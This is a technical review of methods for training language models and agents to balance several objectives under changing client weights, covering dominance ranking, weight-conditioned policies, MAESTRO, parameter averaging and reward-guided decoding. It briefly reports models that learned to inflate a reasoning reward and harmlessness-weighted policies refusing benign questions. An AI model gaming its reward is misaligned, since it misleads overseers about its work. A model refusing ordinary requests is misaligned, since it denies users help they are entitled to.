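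### Using dominance instead of a total

If one answer dominates another, it should rank higher whatever the client's priorities are, so comparing the two does not require weights. Two methods from late 2026 train on such pairs.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, started from GD²PO, which discards any answer that scores above the group's average on one reward and below it on another. If a group averages 0.5 for both speed and quality, GD²PO discards an answer scoring 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for quality, even though it beats an answer scoring 0.5 and 0.3 on both rewards. Xu and colleagues found that 87–88% of discarded answers had a dominance relation of this kind with at least one other answer, and they added a training term that uses those pairs.

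On API-Bank, a test of tool use with 597 questions, a 1.7B Qwen3 model trained with Xu and colleagues' method reached 65.0% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for GD²PO, 61.0% for GDPO and 60.5% for GRPO. The gain over GD²PO was 15 questions in a single run, so it may be partly luck. When they ordered the pairs by total reward instead of dominance, accuracy fell to 61.8%, which suggests that the type of comparison matters, not only the extra data.

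Yamashita and colleagues base the whole training objective on dominance. Suppose three programs have results (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) on three tests. The first dominates the third, and neither can be compared with the second. Training raises the probability that the first program ranks above the third and doesn't constrain where the second ranks.

Their clearest result comes from a toy task in which the policy assembles a small program that is tested on 60 inputs. In every run, the dominance method reached a 90% chance of producing a fully correct program after about 100,000 samples. GRPO with a reward only for full success never reached that level in 512,000 samples, and GRPO with a reward for the share of tests passed reached it in seven of fifteen runs. In one setting, after 153,600 samples, this second version of GRPO passed 98% of tests on average but had a 0.03% chance of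 passing on one particular input. The advantage was smaller on real programming problems, where the 0.6B model trained with the dominance method fully solved 44.7%, compared with 42.5% for the best GRPO version.

Dominance suits tasks where one answer can satisfy every requirement. It doesn't help in choosing between plans A, B and C, because none of them dominates another, so that choice has to depend on the client's weights.

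### Putting the verifiable reward first

Pronesti and colleagues' method, G3PO, ranks correct answers to a prompt above wrong ones and uses the reasoning score only to break ties. It then spaces the advantages evenly from +2 for the top rank to −2 for the bottom. In a group of six with three correct answers, the wrong answer with the best reasoning score ranks fourth and gets an advantage of −0.4. G3PO averaged 42.1% on the seven mathematics benchmarks, against 39.5% for the best weighted sum.

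The researchers credit the strict priority of correctness for the 2.6-point difference, but this is doubtful. When the reasoning score runs from 0 to 1, any weight above 0.5 on correctness puts every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. The best weighted sum used a weight of 0.8, so it ordered the answers exactly as G3PO does. The difference more likely comes from the even spacing, or from chance, since each mathematics result rests on one training run.

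When Pronesti and colleagues trained for three times as long, models trained with either method learned to inflate the reasoning score, but accuracy fell less with G3PO (0.5 points) than with GRPO on the summed rewards (1.6 points). However, G3PO relies completely on the checker. If the checker wrongly rejects a correct answer, even a perfect reasoning score can't rank that answer above one the checker accepted.

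### What may not be traded

Weights describe how much of one objective the client would give up for another, so they are unsuitable for requirements the client won't compromise on. If the client sets a minimum of 0.5 for compliance in the early phase, that rules out Plan A, which scores 0.3, so Plan B is chosen.

A larger weight on compliance does not reliably give the same result. If speed and quality keep their two-to-one ratio and compliance's weight rises from 0.1, plan A still wins until the weight reaches 0.2, B wins from there until about 0.41, and C wins after that. A very large weight therefore gives up most of the speed for more compliance than the client asked for. Even a weight that works now can fail later. If B's compliance fell to 0.45, a weight of 0.3 would still select B, although B would be below the minimum.

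Large penalties also cause problems in training. Suppose three valid answers score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and an invalid one gets −10. GRPO gives the valid answers advantages of 0.56, 0.58 and 0.60, so the policy learns almost nothing about which is best. Without the invalid answer, they would get −1.22, 0 and +1.22. *SLIC* (2026), a paper on training small language models to design analogue circuits, describes this problem. It normalises validity and performance separately, and compares performance only among designs that the simulator could measure.

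Agnihotri's method for holding objectives above thresholds has a fuller account in a conference paper by Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*. The method, MOPO, works from comparisons between answers. It maximises the probability that the policy's answer wins on a primary objective, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, subject to

average probability of winning on objective k ≥ bₖ

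for each of the other objectives. To solve this, MOPO gives each of those objectives a multiplier, λₖ. The multiplier rises while the objective is below its threshold and falls towards zero when the objective is above it. It acts as a weight that training adjusts, and once the threshold is no longer binding, further improvement on that objective earns nothing. A very large fixed weight would keep rewarding it.

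The constraint's threshold applies to an average over many prompts, so a policy can meet it while some individual answers fail badly. Agnihotri also warns in his dissertation that methods based on multipliers or penalties often enforce constraints weakly or oscillate. Because suitable thresholds are hard to know in advance, the practical version of MOPO periodically resets them to a fraction of what an earlier version of the policy achieved. This limits how far performance can fall but doesn't enforce a client's specified minimum.

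Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on Zephyr-7B with rewards for helpfulness, humour and harmlessness. Training on helpfulness alone gave normalised scores of 0.76 for helpfulness, −0.42 for humour and −0.23 for harmlessness. MOPO's scores were much more even, at 0.39, 0.22 and 0.17 respectively, though a competing method scored higher on harmlessness, at 0.23.

If every output must obey a rule, the system has to check each one and be able to reject it. Someone also has to decide who has the authority to set such rules. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a training scheme that combines separately normalised scores, for objectives that can be traded off, with a veto to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the rewards.

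None of these methods alone makes a policy adaptable. They improve training for weights, rankings or thresholds that are fixed before or during training, and a client cannot change these in the finished policy because it does not take them as input. To follow new weights, a policy needs to take them as input and to have been trained on many different weight vectors.

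## Training one policy that takes the weights as an input

In the example project, a weight-conditioned manager would receive the weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) as part of its input until step 35 and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) after it. The same network, with unchanged parameters, would choose plan A before the change and plan B afterwards.

### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training maximises the return for a single weight vector. A weight-conditioned policy has to do well under many, so its training maximises an average over them:

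J(θ) = E[w · V(θ, w)].

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and w for a weight vector drawn at random. V(θ, w) is the list of expected returns, one per objective, when the network acts with w as its input, and the dot is the usual weighted sum. Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a weight vector, say (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).
2. Give it to the policy along with a task, and let the policy act.
3. Score the result on every objective, for example (0.9, 0.4, 0.3).
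4. Combine the scores using the weights from step 1, which gives 0.69.
5. Adjust the parameters so that results with high totals become more likely under those weights.

Step 4 has to use the weights that the policy received. If developers gave the policy random weights but always computed the total with fixed ones, it would learn to ignore the weights it was given. In the example, when training draws weights evenly from all possible vectors, a policy that ignores them averages at most 0.65, by always choosing plan B, while a policy that always picks the best plan for its weights averages 0.73.

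Training methods that compare several outputs with each other also need to generate those outputs under the same weights, so that they compare attempts at the same trade-off. *ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) applies this loop to models that generate images and video. For each prompt, it draws one weight vector and generates a group of outputs under it. It normalises each reward within the group, as GDPO does, and applies the weights only when adding up the resulting losses. One of the paper's models lets a user move gradually from a photorealistic image to a sketch.

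### From stored policies to a single network

The idea comes from research on agents in games and simulations. In *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005) pointed out that a small number of optimal policies may cover the infinitely many weight vectors well. Their agent stores each policy it has learned along with that policy's list of returns. When the weights change, it multiplies every stored list by the new weights, selects the policy with the highest total without any training, and then trains that policy further to improve it.

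Storing policies becomes awkward when priorities change faster than an agent can learn. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) proposed a single network that takes both the state and the weights as inputs. For each action, the network estimates the future return on each objective. The agent multiplies these estimates by the weights, adds them up, and takes the action with the highest total. The network trains on each recorded experience under both the current weights and weights from earlier in the run, so that it doesn't forget old trade-offs while learning new ones.

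They tested it on Minecart, a simulation in which a cart digs up two kinds of ore and sells them at a base. The weights are the prices of the ores and the fuel, and each of seven price ranges has its own best policy. The table gives the average regret per episode over the last 250,000 steps.

| Method | New weights every 50,000 steps | Weights drift to a new target over 10 episodes |
|---|---|---|
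| Network without the weights as an input | 0.275 | 0.258 |
| Library of stored networks | 0.139 | 0.670 |
| Weight-conditioned network | 0.184 | **0.069** |
| Weight-conditioned network trained only on the current weights | 0.316 | **0.065** |

The library worked well when the agent had time to train each network and badly when the weights kept changing. Providing the weights as an input was not enough by itself. When changes were rare, the conditioned network that trained only on the current weights did worse than the network with no weight input, because it had overfitted to the old weights by the time new ones arrived. In the same setting, keeping a varied store of past experience cut the full conditioned network's regret from 0.184 to 0.068 and reduced the library's to 0.063.

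All of these agents went on learning as the weights changed, so the experiment doesn't isolate adaptation without retraining. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, separated the two. Their agent trains across the whole range of weights, learning from each recorded step under many weight vectors, and afterwards someone gives it a weight vector and it acts accordingly. (It can also infer hidden weights from rewards.)

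Their training rule, envelope Q-learning, shares discoveries between weight vectors. Q(s, a, w) is the network's estimate of the list of returns that follows from taking action a in state s and then acting on weights w. After the agent earns rewards r and reaches state s′, the update moves the estimate towards

y = r + γ Q(s′, a\*, w\*),

where a\* and w\* are the action and weight vector that together maximise w · Q(s′, a, w′) over all a and w′. A simpler method would search over actions only and keep w′ equal to w.

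For example, suppose the network still predicts plan A's scores for the rest of the job under the middle weights, but already predicts plan B's under slightly different weights. The simpler update for the middle weights would use A's scores, which have a weighted total of 0.48. The envelope update compares both sets of scores under the middle weights and uses B's, which total 0.73. Yang and colleagues proved that repeating the exact update converges to the best achievable total for every weight vector. The search over all weights is only approximate with a neural network, but they still reported a twofold average improvement under random weights on the video game Super Mario Bros.

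Successor features, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2016, are another way to reuse what an agent has learned. For each stored policy, the agent learns the expected future total of each of several features of the environment. If the features are the objectives, these totals are the same list of returns as before, and summing them with new weights immediately gives the policy's value. With generalized policy improvement, the agent then takes the action in each state that has the highest value under any stored policy. Suppose one policy collects only red objects, another collects only blue ones, and the client values both equally. The agent starts with whichever colour is worth more from its position, then collects the other once those objects are gone. If the values are accurate, the combined policy does at least as well as the best stored one.

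### Do these methods break when the weights shift?

Masters and colleagues write that methods based on weighted sums and methods that learn a set of Pareto-optimal policies both "break when preference weights shift online". This is true of a policy fitted to one weight vector. In Minecart with drifting weights, the network without a weight input settled on a single policy and used it whatever the weights were. Its regret was nearly four times that of the network that took the weights as an input.

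For stored policies, whether the claim holds depends on when they are trained. The library in Minecart failed because its networks never had time to converge, but developers can avoid this problem by finishing training before deployment. For weight-conditioned policies, the claim is wrong, because the weights are an input and are meant to vary. Yang and colleagues had published a counterexample six years earlier.

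Changing the weights in the middle of a project raises difficulties that changing them between projects doesn't. If the weights stayed constant within each training project, training may have included few rushed, half-finished projects with weights that put compliance first, and the policy may handle them badly. Varying the weights within training projects would help.

The policy also acts as if the current weights will last. This does no harm in the example because each plan's scores are the same at every step. But suppose that skipping the paperwork before step 35 made compliance work much slower after step 70. Only a manager that expected the weights to change would then do some of the paperwork early. *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences* begins to address this by modelling how preferences change as part of the learning problem.

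### Ways of giving a language model the weights

A language model can receive a client's priorities as target scores in the prompt, as settings inside the network, or as weights in the prompt. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) compares its own method, MAESTRO, with methods of all three kinds.

Rewards-in-Context, published in 2024, uses target scores. Developers score existing answers with reward models, write the scores into the prompts and fine-tune the model to reproduce each answer given its scores. When the model is used, the prompt contains the scores the client wants. This avoids reinforcement learning, but somebody has to turn the client's weights into targets, which requires knowing the range of each reward. A client can also easily request an impossible combination, such as 0.9 on speed, quality and compliance, which none of plans A, B and C achieves. According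 to He and colleagues, the method also has no explicit step for improving the policy, which limits how far it can push the Pareto front outwards.

Panacea adds a small adapter to each layer of the network and uses the weights as some of the adapter's singular values, which set how strongly each part of the adapter acts. Conditional language policies keep several copies of some parameters and mix them in proportions that depend on the weights. Both methods adapt to new weights without retraining, but the operator needs access to the model's internals. *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also feeds weights into the network, by adding a signal to its last hidden layer. A small second network works out these weights from the prompt, so the client doesn't set them directly.

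A practical advantage of writing the weights in the prompt is that anyone who can send the model text can change them after training. MO-ODPO takes this approach. For each prompt, it draws a weight vector, generates two answers, marks the one with the higher weighted total as better, and trains on that comparison with direct preference optimization. Training uses only which answer scored higher, so a win by 0.01 has the same effect as a win by 0.5. When Lee and colleagues reproduced the method on a 7B model, the answers hardly varied with the weights. The original experiments used a larger model and full fine-tuning and did find a spread of trade-offs, so the failure may be due more to the setup than to the method.

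MOC, a method by He and colleagues, puts each weight after a special marker at the start of the prompt. It trains on eleven preset weight vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, and fits a 7B model on a single GPU. Besides maximising the weighted total, it penalises the mean squared difference between the average scores and the weights when that difference exceeds a threshold. This brings outputs closely in line with the weights, but it also changes what the weights mean, because a weight of 0.6 on speed becomes partly a request for a speed score near 0.6. Under the early weights, the penalty alone would rank a plan scoring exactly (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) above plan A, even though plan A scores higher on all three objectives. MOC relies on the weighted total to counteract this, and recalculates the balance between the two terms during training.

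In tests on humour and helpfulness, MOC's answers covered a hypervolume of 14.2, compared with 6.7 for Rewards-in-Context. The margin was smaller on harmlessness and helpfulness, at 10.2 to 9.3. For both pairs, the order of MOC's results also matched the order of the weights exactly. He and colleagues tried four random sets of weight vectors that were not used in training and found no obvious drop in performance. Every new vector lay between two training vectors, because the training set included both extremes.

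### Which weights to train on

Someone has to choose how often each weight vector appears in training. In the example, plan A is best for 23% of vectors if they are drawn evenly. If no training vector puts more than half the weight on one objective, plan A is best for only 5% of them, and the client's opening weights, which put 0.6 on speed, never appear.

Most of these methods draw weights from a Dirichlet or similar distribution. With two objectives, the Dirichlet has two parameters, α₁ and α₂. When both are 1, every split of the weight is equally likely. When both are 5, most draws are close to an even split, and when both are 0.5, draws tend toward the extremes, where one objective gets nearly all the weight.

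Lee and colleagues trained the same policy with each of these settings. The setting of 5 gave the best front of the three on harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst on humour and helpfulness, because the answers bunched together instead of spreading along the front. Sampling near the extremes restored the spread. The best setting had also varied for MO-ODPO, at 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another. Nobody knows before training which weights will be hard, and the hard ones may change as the policy improves.

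Averaging makes the problem worse. Suppose 10% of the training weights are hard, and a change to the policy raises the total by 0.1 under each of the other weights but lowers it by 0.1 under each hard one. The average rises by 0.08, so training keeps the change even though the policy now does worse under the weights it already handled worst.

MAESTRO replaces the fixed distribution with an adversary, meaning a component that training adjusts in the opposite direction to the policy. The objective becomes

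max over θ, min over α, of E[w · V(θ, w)], with w drawn from Dirichlet(α).

Training alternates between two updates. One shifts the distribution α towards weights under which the policy currently scores poorly, and the other improves the policy on weights drawn from α. Lee and colleagues use a distribution because always training on the single worst weight vector would make the training target change abruptly whenever the worst vector changed.

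For the adversary's update, the current policy writes eight answers under weights drawn from the current distribution. Each parameter then changes by the rule

αᵢ ← αᵢ × exp(−η gᵢ),

where η sets the size of the step (0.1 for two objectives) and gᵢ is the average over the answers of

(R − b) × (ln wᵢ − ψ(αᵢ) + ψ(α₁ + … + αₙ)).

R is an answer's weighted total and b is the average total for the batch. The second bracket is the logarithm of the weight on objective i minus its expected value, which comes from the digamma function ψ. If answers with high weight on objective i have below-average totals, gᵢ is negative and αᵢ grows.

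For example, suppose both parameters start at 1 and the batch has two answers. The answer under weights (0.8, 0.2) gets a total of 0.3, and the one under (0.2, 0.8) gets 0.7. Then g₁ is about −0.14 and g₂ about 0.14, so α₁ rises to 1.014 and α₂ falls to 0.986. On average, the next draws will put slightly more weight on the first objective, which was doing badly. To stop a reward with large numbers from dominating, the adversary's totals use each answer's approximate rank within the batch instead of its raw score. Rescaling the rewards to a known range worked about as well.

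This rule has a weakness in principle, because a low total does not necessarily mean high regret. In the example, a perfect manager scores 0.9 when all the weight is on speed but only 0.58 under weights of about (0.45, 0.09, 0.46), where the three plans tie. An adversary based on totals would concentrate on those weights even though the manager could not improve there. Measuring regret would avoid this, but it requires knowing the best possible score for every weight vector, which takes a lot of computation to find.

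### How well MAESTRO works

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the 2023 model LLaMA-2-7B on two sets of conversations (HH-RLHF and BeaverTails) and on summarising Reddit posts. They rewarded harmlessness, helpfulness and humour in the conversations, and quality and faithfulness to the post in the summaries. The prompt opens with a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective.

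One BeaverTails user asks which animals they can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks, rabbits and others. With equal weights, it gives a similar list and advises checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer.

The table compares methods on harmlessness and helpfulness in BeaverTails. The last column gives each method's lowest weighted return across the eleven tested weight vectors. Bone Soups, the strongest competing method, merges separately trained models.

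| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy per weight vector | 101.94 | – | – |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 0.41 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 0.32 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 0.02 |
| MAESTRO | **8.95** | **10.59** | **0.76** |

Training a separate policy for each of the eleven vectors took 101.94 GPU hours, or about 9.3 hours each. MAESTRO learned the whole range of trade-offs in roughly the GPU time needed to train one of these policies. Its front also matched or beat that of the separate policies, so sharing one network did not reduce performance in these tests. A reduction would matter for the choice between a fixed and an adaptive policy, because a network that carried out every plan 10% less well than a specialist would lose to plan B in the example project.

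The gains were largest where objectives conflicted. On summaries, MAESTRO's hypervolume (1.478) was practically the same as Bone Soups' (1.470), and MAESTRO's worst return was lower. The two summary rewards are almost unrelated, so there was little trade-off to learn. When the researchers used a different reward model to score summary quality, MAESTRO produced nearly the same summary whatever the weights, and even separately trained policies differed only slightly. The researchers did not compare MAESTRO with MOC.

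They also changed the objectives in the prompt without further training. They gave a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness instructions such as "Be 80% humorous, 20% helpful", and asked another policy, trained on humor and helpfulness, to balance harmlessness and helpfulness. The answers spanned a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's answers to the same instructions, and traced most of a front. This suggests that the policies had learned to act on percentages in general. The evidence is limited, though, because both pairs included helpfulness, so only one objective was new each time. The starting model's weak response is also partly due to its age and size, and a newer model might follow such instructions better without special training.

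A policy may learn to score well on a particular reward model instead of pursuing the objective behind it. To check for this, Lee and colleagues rescored each method's existing answers for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while the front of Rewards-in-Context collapsed on both sets of conversations, apparently because learning to reproduce answers from target scores had made it depend closely on the original reward models.

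The check also exposed a fault in the harmlessness reward for HH-RLHF. When most of the weight was on harmlessness, policies refused to answer questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while the new one penalised them. All the methods had this problem, and adding the weights as an input can't correct it, because a client who raises the weight on harmlessness gets more of whatever the reward model measures.

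MAESTRO's policy trains on raw scores from reward models that use different scales, so "50% harmless, 50% helpful" does not guarantee that the two objectives have equal influence.

### New weights and new tasks in robot control

Outside language models, *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) clearly compares adapting with and without retraining. The policy takes numerical weights and a written description of the preference as input. It was trained on recordings of simulated robots that walk, hop or swim, with two or three objectives each, first on a large, uneven set and then on the best recordings. The researchers removed 30% of the recordings, leaving gaps in the range of weights, and tested the policy on weights from those gaps.

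They did this once with the policy unchanged and once after 1,000 extra gradient steps on recordings from the gaps, which counts as retraining. The table gives the hypervolume in each case, on a different scale for each robot.

| Robot | New policy after 1,000 steps | Trained policy, no further steps | Trained policy after 1,000 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5.04 | 5.70 | 5.83 |
| HalfCheetah | 4.00 | 5.69 | 5.73 |
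| Hopper | 0.91 | 1.95 | 1.89 |
| Walker2d | 4.80 | 4.87 | 5.05 |
| Swimmer | 2.79 | 3.03 | 3.09 |
| Hopper, three objectives | 2.13 | 3.63 | 3.66 |

Retraining changed the hypervolume by between −3% and +4%, so the policy had already learned most of what it needed for the new weights. Retraining had a larger effect on how evenly the results covered the front, especially for Hopper with three objectives.

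The researchers also tested the method on a robot that was not used in training, and the policy did better after 1,000 gradient steps than without them. This test changed the environment and involved retraining, so it provides little evidence about how the policy would handle a client who changes their mind.

Performance depended mainly on the numerical weights. On Hopper, removing them lowered the hypervolume from 2.08 to 1.92, while removing the written descriptions made no difference. However, the descriptions came from fixed templates that restated the numbers, so this result doesn't show how well the policy would follow a client's own words.

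### Budgets with verifiable rewards

MOC and MAESTRO rely on learned reward models, but the same training loop can use automatic checks. L1, a reasoning model that Aggarwal and Welleck trained in 2025, takes a token budget in its prompt. During training, the budget varies from problem to problem, and the reward is a check on the final answer minus a penalty for the difference between the requested and actual lengths. The GDPO experiments on mathematics instead used a fixed 4,000-token limit in the reward, so an operator could not change it after training.

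A weight on brevity describes how much accuracy the client would give up to save a token, so the policy can still write more when a problem is hard, whereas a budget fixes the length and lets accuracy vary. Budgets are easier to state and to check, since anyone can count tokens, and they suit a client who has a deadline. They work less well for a client who wants quality to count three times as much as speed, because someone would have to work out a different budget for each task.

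### From short answers to a 100-step project

The language-model results come from small models with two or three objectives, while workflows in Manager Agent Gym have five to seven. Each added objective makes the range of weights much harder to cover. MAESTRO's three-objective test used only 13 weight vectors, but even a coarse grid for seven objectives has thousands. An adversary that learns from eight answers at a time would also have far more combinations to explore.

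The tests also kept the weights fixed throughout each answer, and MAESTRO's answers were at most 128 tokens long. This may not matter much for a manager that acts step by step, since the operator can change the weights in the prompt before the next action. Changing the weights halfway through a long report is harder, because the model would have to continue from text it wrote under the old weights or start again.

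A project's history could also weaken the effect of the weights. Lee and colleagues suggest that the additional text in longer prompts can reduce the opening instruction's influence on the answer, and they credit training with keeping the instruction effective on BeaverTails. Those prompts were limited to 512 tokens. By step 35, a manager's prompt could contain a far longer record, nearly all of it from when speed was the top priority.

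All of these methods also need someone to supply the weights. A client who returns a draft marked "too rushed" has given the manager useful information, but a weight-conditioned policy can't take that comment as input.

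## Combining objectives while the answer is generated

A weight-conditioned policy needs training on many weight vectors before use. An operator can instead prepare a separate component for each objective and combine the components once the client states the weights. The components can be whole models, whose parameters or next-word probabilities the operator mixes. They can also be reward models that guide a frozen model (one whose parameters stay fixed), or small adjustments to the numbers passed between a model's layers. These options differ in how much training and storage they need and how much they slow down each answer.

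### Averaging parameters

Rewarded Soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from one model and fine-tunes a copy of it for each objective. When the client gives the weights, the operator computes

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₖθₖ,

where θᵢ is the list of all the parameters in copy i. In the example project, the early manager would be 60% speed copy, 30% quality copy and 10% compliance copy. The operator then runs this one averaged model at normal speed. The main cost is training and storing k copies, although storage is cheap if each copy differs from the original only by a small adapter.

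When the weights change at step 35, the model gets new parameters through arithmetic on stored ones, which is closer to switching between stored policies than to retraining.

Averaging relies on a model's behaviour changing roughly linearly as its parameters move from one copy's values to another's. Neural networks do not always behave this way. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b returns the input unchanged when (a, b) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), but the average of these two settings is (0, 0), which always returns zero. Copies of the same starting model usually stay close enough together to avoid this problem, but the average becomes less reliable as training moves them further apart.

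A model that averages two specialists may also miss good compromises, because neither specialist was trained to make them. Bone Soups, a 2025 method, therefore trains its models on mixtures of the rewards. Suppose the operator trains one model with weights (0.7, 0.3) and another with (0.3, 0.7). For a client with weights (0.6, 0.4), the operator finds the first model's share, a, by solving 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.6. This gives a = 0.75, so the operator averages the models in the ratio 75 to 25. For weights of (0.9, 0.1), the same method gives shares of 1.5 and −0.5, so the operator has to extrapolate beyond both models, where the linearity assumption is weakest.

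### Multiplying next-word probabilities

Multi-objective decoding, which Shi and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the specialists separate and combines their predictions for each word. The rule follows from the RLHF solution, in which the best policy for reward rᵢ, given the original model π₀ and penalty strength β, is

πᵢ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) e^(rᵢ(x, y)/β).

Rearranging gives rᵢ = β log(πᵢ/π₀), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The client wants the policy that is best for the weighted sum of the rewards, which is proportional to π₀ e^((w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ)/β). Substituting for each reward turns this into

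π₀ × (π₁/π₀)^w₁ × … × (πₖ/π₀)^wₖ.

The weights sum to one, so π₀ cancels and leaves

π(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w₁ × … × πₖ(y|x)^wₖ.

The operator therefore raises each specialist's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose the manager's next word must be "ship" or "review". The speed specialist gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the compliance specialist gives 0.1 and 0.9. With equal weights, "ship" gets √(0.8 × 0.1) = 0.283 and "review" gets √(0.2 × 0.9) = 0.424. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives "ship" a probability of 0.40. With weights of 0.9 on speed and 0.1 on compliance, that probability rises to about 0.74.

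Equal weights favour "review" because the compliance specialist is more confident. It gives "review" nine times the probability of "ship", while the speed specialist gives "ship" only four times the probability of "review". "Ship" becomes the more likely word only when the speed specialist has more than about 61% of the weight. A specialist that training has made overconfident therefore has more influence than its weight suggests, as does a reward with a large scale.

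The formula is exact for whole answers but only approximate when the operator applies it word by word. Suppose the two specialists would continue identically after "ship" but disagree after "review", where one gives two possible continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each continuation of "review" then gets a weight of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, for a total of 0.6, compared with 1 after "ship". The exact policy accounts for this difference and would begin with "ship" 53% of the time. Word-by-word decoding does so only 40% of the time because it ignores later words when choosing the first.

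Parameter averaging and multi-objective decoding would give identical results if the network's outputs before conversion to probabilities were linear in its parameters. In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested both methods with specialists in helpfulness and harmlessness that they had trained from Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model. Over eleven weight vectors, multi-objective decoding reached a hypervolume of 90.0, while Rewarded Soups, the parameter averaging method, reached only 69.8, so the linear approximation was evidently poor in this case. Multi-objective decoding needs more computation, however, because every specialist has to run for every word.

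### Guiding a frozen model with reward models

If the main model is very large, even one fine-tuned copy per objective may be too expensive. A smaller reward model can guide it instead, but ordinary reward models score finished answers and are unreliable on half-written ones. Completing the answer for every candidate word before scoring it would be very slow.

GenARM, published in 2025, solves this by using a small language model as the reward model. Its reward for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities that it gives to the answer's words, so each word has its own score. Developers train it on pairs of answers in the same way as other reward models, with a separate model for each objective. If ρᵢ is the next-word probability from reward model i, the guided model chooses words with probability

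π(next word) ∝ π₀(next word) × ρ₁^(w₁/β) × … × ρₖ^(wₖ/β).

Here π₀ is the frozen model, and it no longer cancels. Suppose it gives "ship" a probability of 0.7, and the reward models give the same probabilities as the two specialists above. With equal weights and β = 1, the combined probability of "ship" is 0.61. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.04. The operator thus has to set both the weights and β, which determines how far the guidance can override the frozen model.

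GenARM runs k reward models beside the main one, and nothing in their separate training prepares them to work together. Lin and colleagues' method, PARM, replaces them with a single reward model that takes the weights as an input. As with a weight-conditioned policy, each training step draws a weight vector, which here weights the errors on each objective's comparisons. The reward model's parameters are

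θ(w) = θ₀ + s B W(w) A.

A and B are thin matrices that pass the signal through a bottleneck of eight numbers, W is a small matrix between them, and s is a scaling factor. One 4 × 4 block of W is the same for all clients. A linear layer computes another from the client's priority weights, so sixteen numbers in each adapted matrix depend directly on those priorities. Removing the shared block lowered hypervolume from 113.4 to 104.4.

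Lin and colleagues write that using one reward model makes generation k times faster, but they measured a smaller gain. With three objectives and a 1.1B reward model guiding a frozen 7B model, generating 512 tokens took 39.0 seconds with PARM and 48.4 with GenARM. Removing two small reward models saves only about a fifth of the time because the 7B model has to run in either case.

In February 2026, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, argued that PARM's separate parameters for each objective get in each other's way. UniARM computes one set of features for all objectives and then rescales and shifts them:

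h̃ = (1 + γ) ⊙ h + η,

where h is the list of shared features and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The scale γ and the shift η depend on a weighted average of numerical representations of the objectives' written descriptions. Training also uses comparisons that reward models label by the weighted total, in addition to those for single objectives.

The table shows Xie and colleagues' results for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each 7B reward model guides a frozen model of 7B or 65B parameters. The weighted total is an average over eleven weight vectors. Their PARM scores differ slightly from those in Lin and colleagues' paper, so only numbers from the same paper are comparable.

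| Method | Hypervolume, 7B | Weighted total, 7B | Hypervolume, 65B | Weighted total, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 97.7 | 1.78 | 111.7 | 1.99 |
| PARM | 109.0 | 2.75 | 120.9 | 3.52 |
| UniARM | **129.2** | **3.58** | **131.8** | **3.76** |

The 7B reward models worked well with a model nine times their size, without any fine-tuning of the larger model. Without the extra comparisons, UniARM kept about 70% of its hypervolume gain over PARM on the 7B model, so the new design accounts for most of the gain. However, reward models both supplied the training labels and scored the test answers, so some of the improvement may come from closer agreement with the models doing the scoring. Lee and colleagues checked for this risk with MAESTRO.

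Whoever sets the weights can also turn harmlessness off. When Lin and colleagues asked a PARM-guided model for help with insurance fraud, it listed methods of fraud with all the weight on helpfulness and refused with all the weight on harmlessness. With equal weights, it advised keeping claims accurate and well documented.

In *ProSocialAlign*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) try to remove harmful behaviour before weighting the objectives. They fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful answers, find the parameters that change most, and subtract a multiple of those changes from the original model. A reward model like PARM then balances empathy, sensitivity, truthfulness, helpfulness and a non-judgemental tone. They describe the first stage as a hard constraint, but subtracting the changes only makes harmful text less likely.

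### Using the model as its own reward model

All of these reward models need training data for each objective, which is a problem if the client thinks of a new one during the project. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, avoid the training by comparing the model's predictions with and without a written description of the objective. For objective k with description cₖ, the reward for a word is

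R̂ₖ = β log(π₀(word | text so far, cₖ) / π₀(word | text so far)).

If adding "use concise language" to the prompt doubles a word's probability, that word gets a positive reward for conciseness. Luo and colleagues call this reward a surrogate because it measures how the model responds to a description, which may differ from what the client means by it. In their comparison, the surrogates agreed with the judgements of two larger language models on how to rank the objectives in 66–72% of cases.

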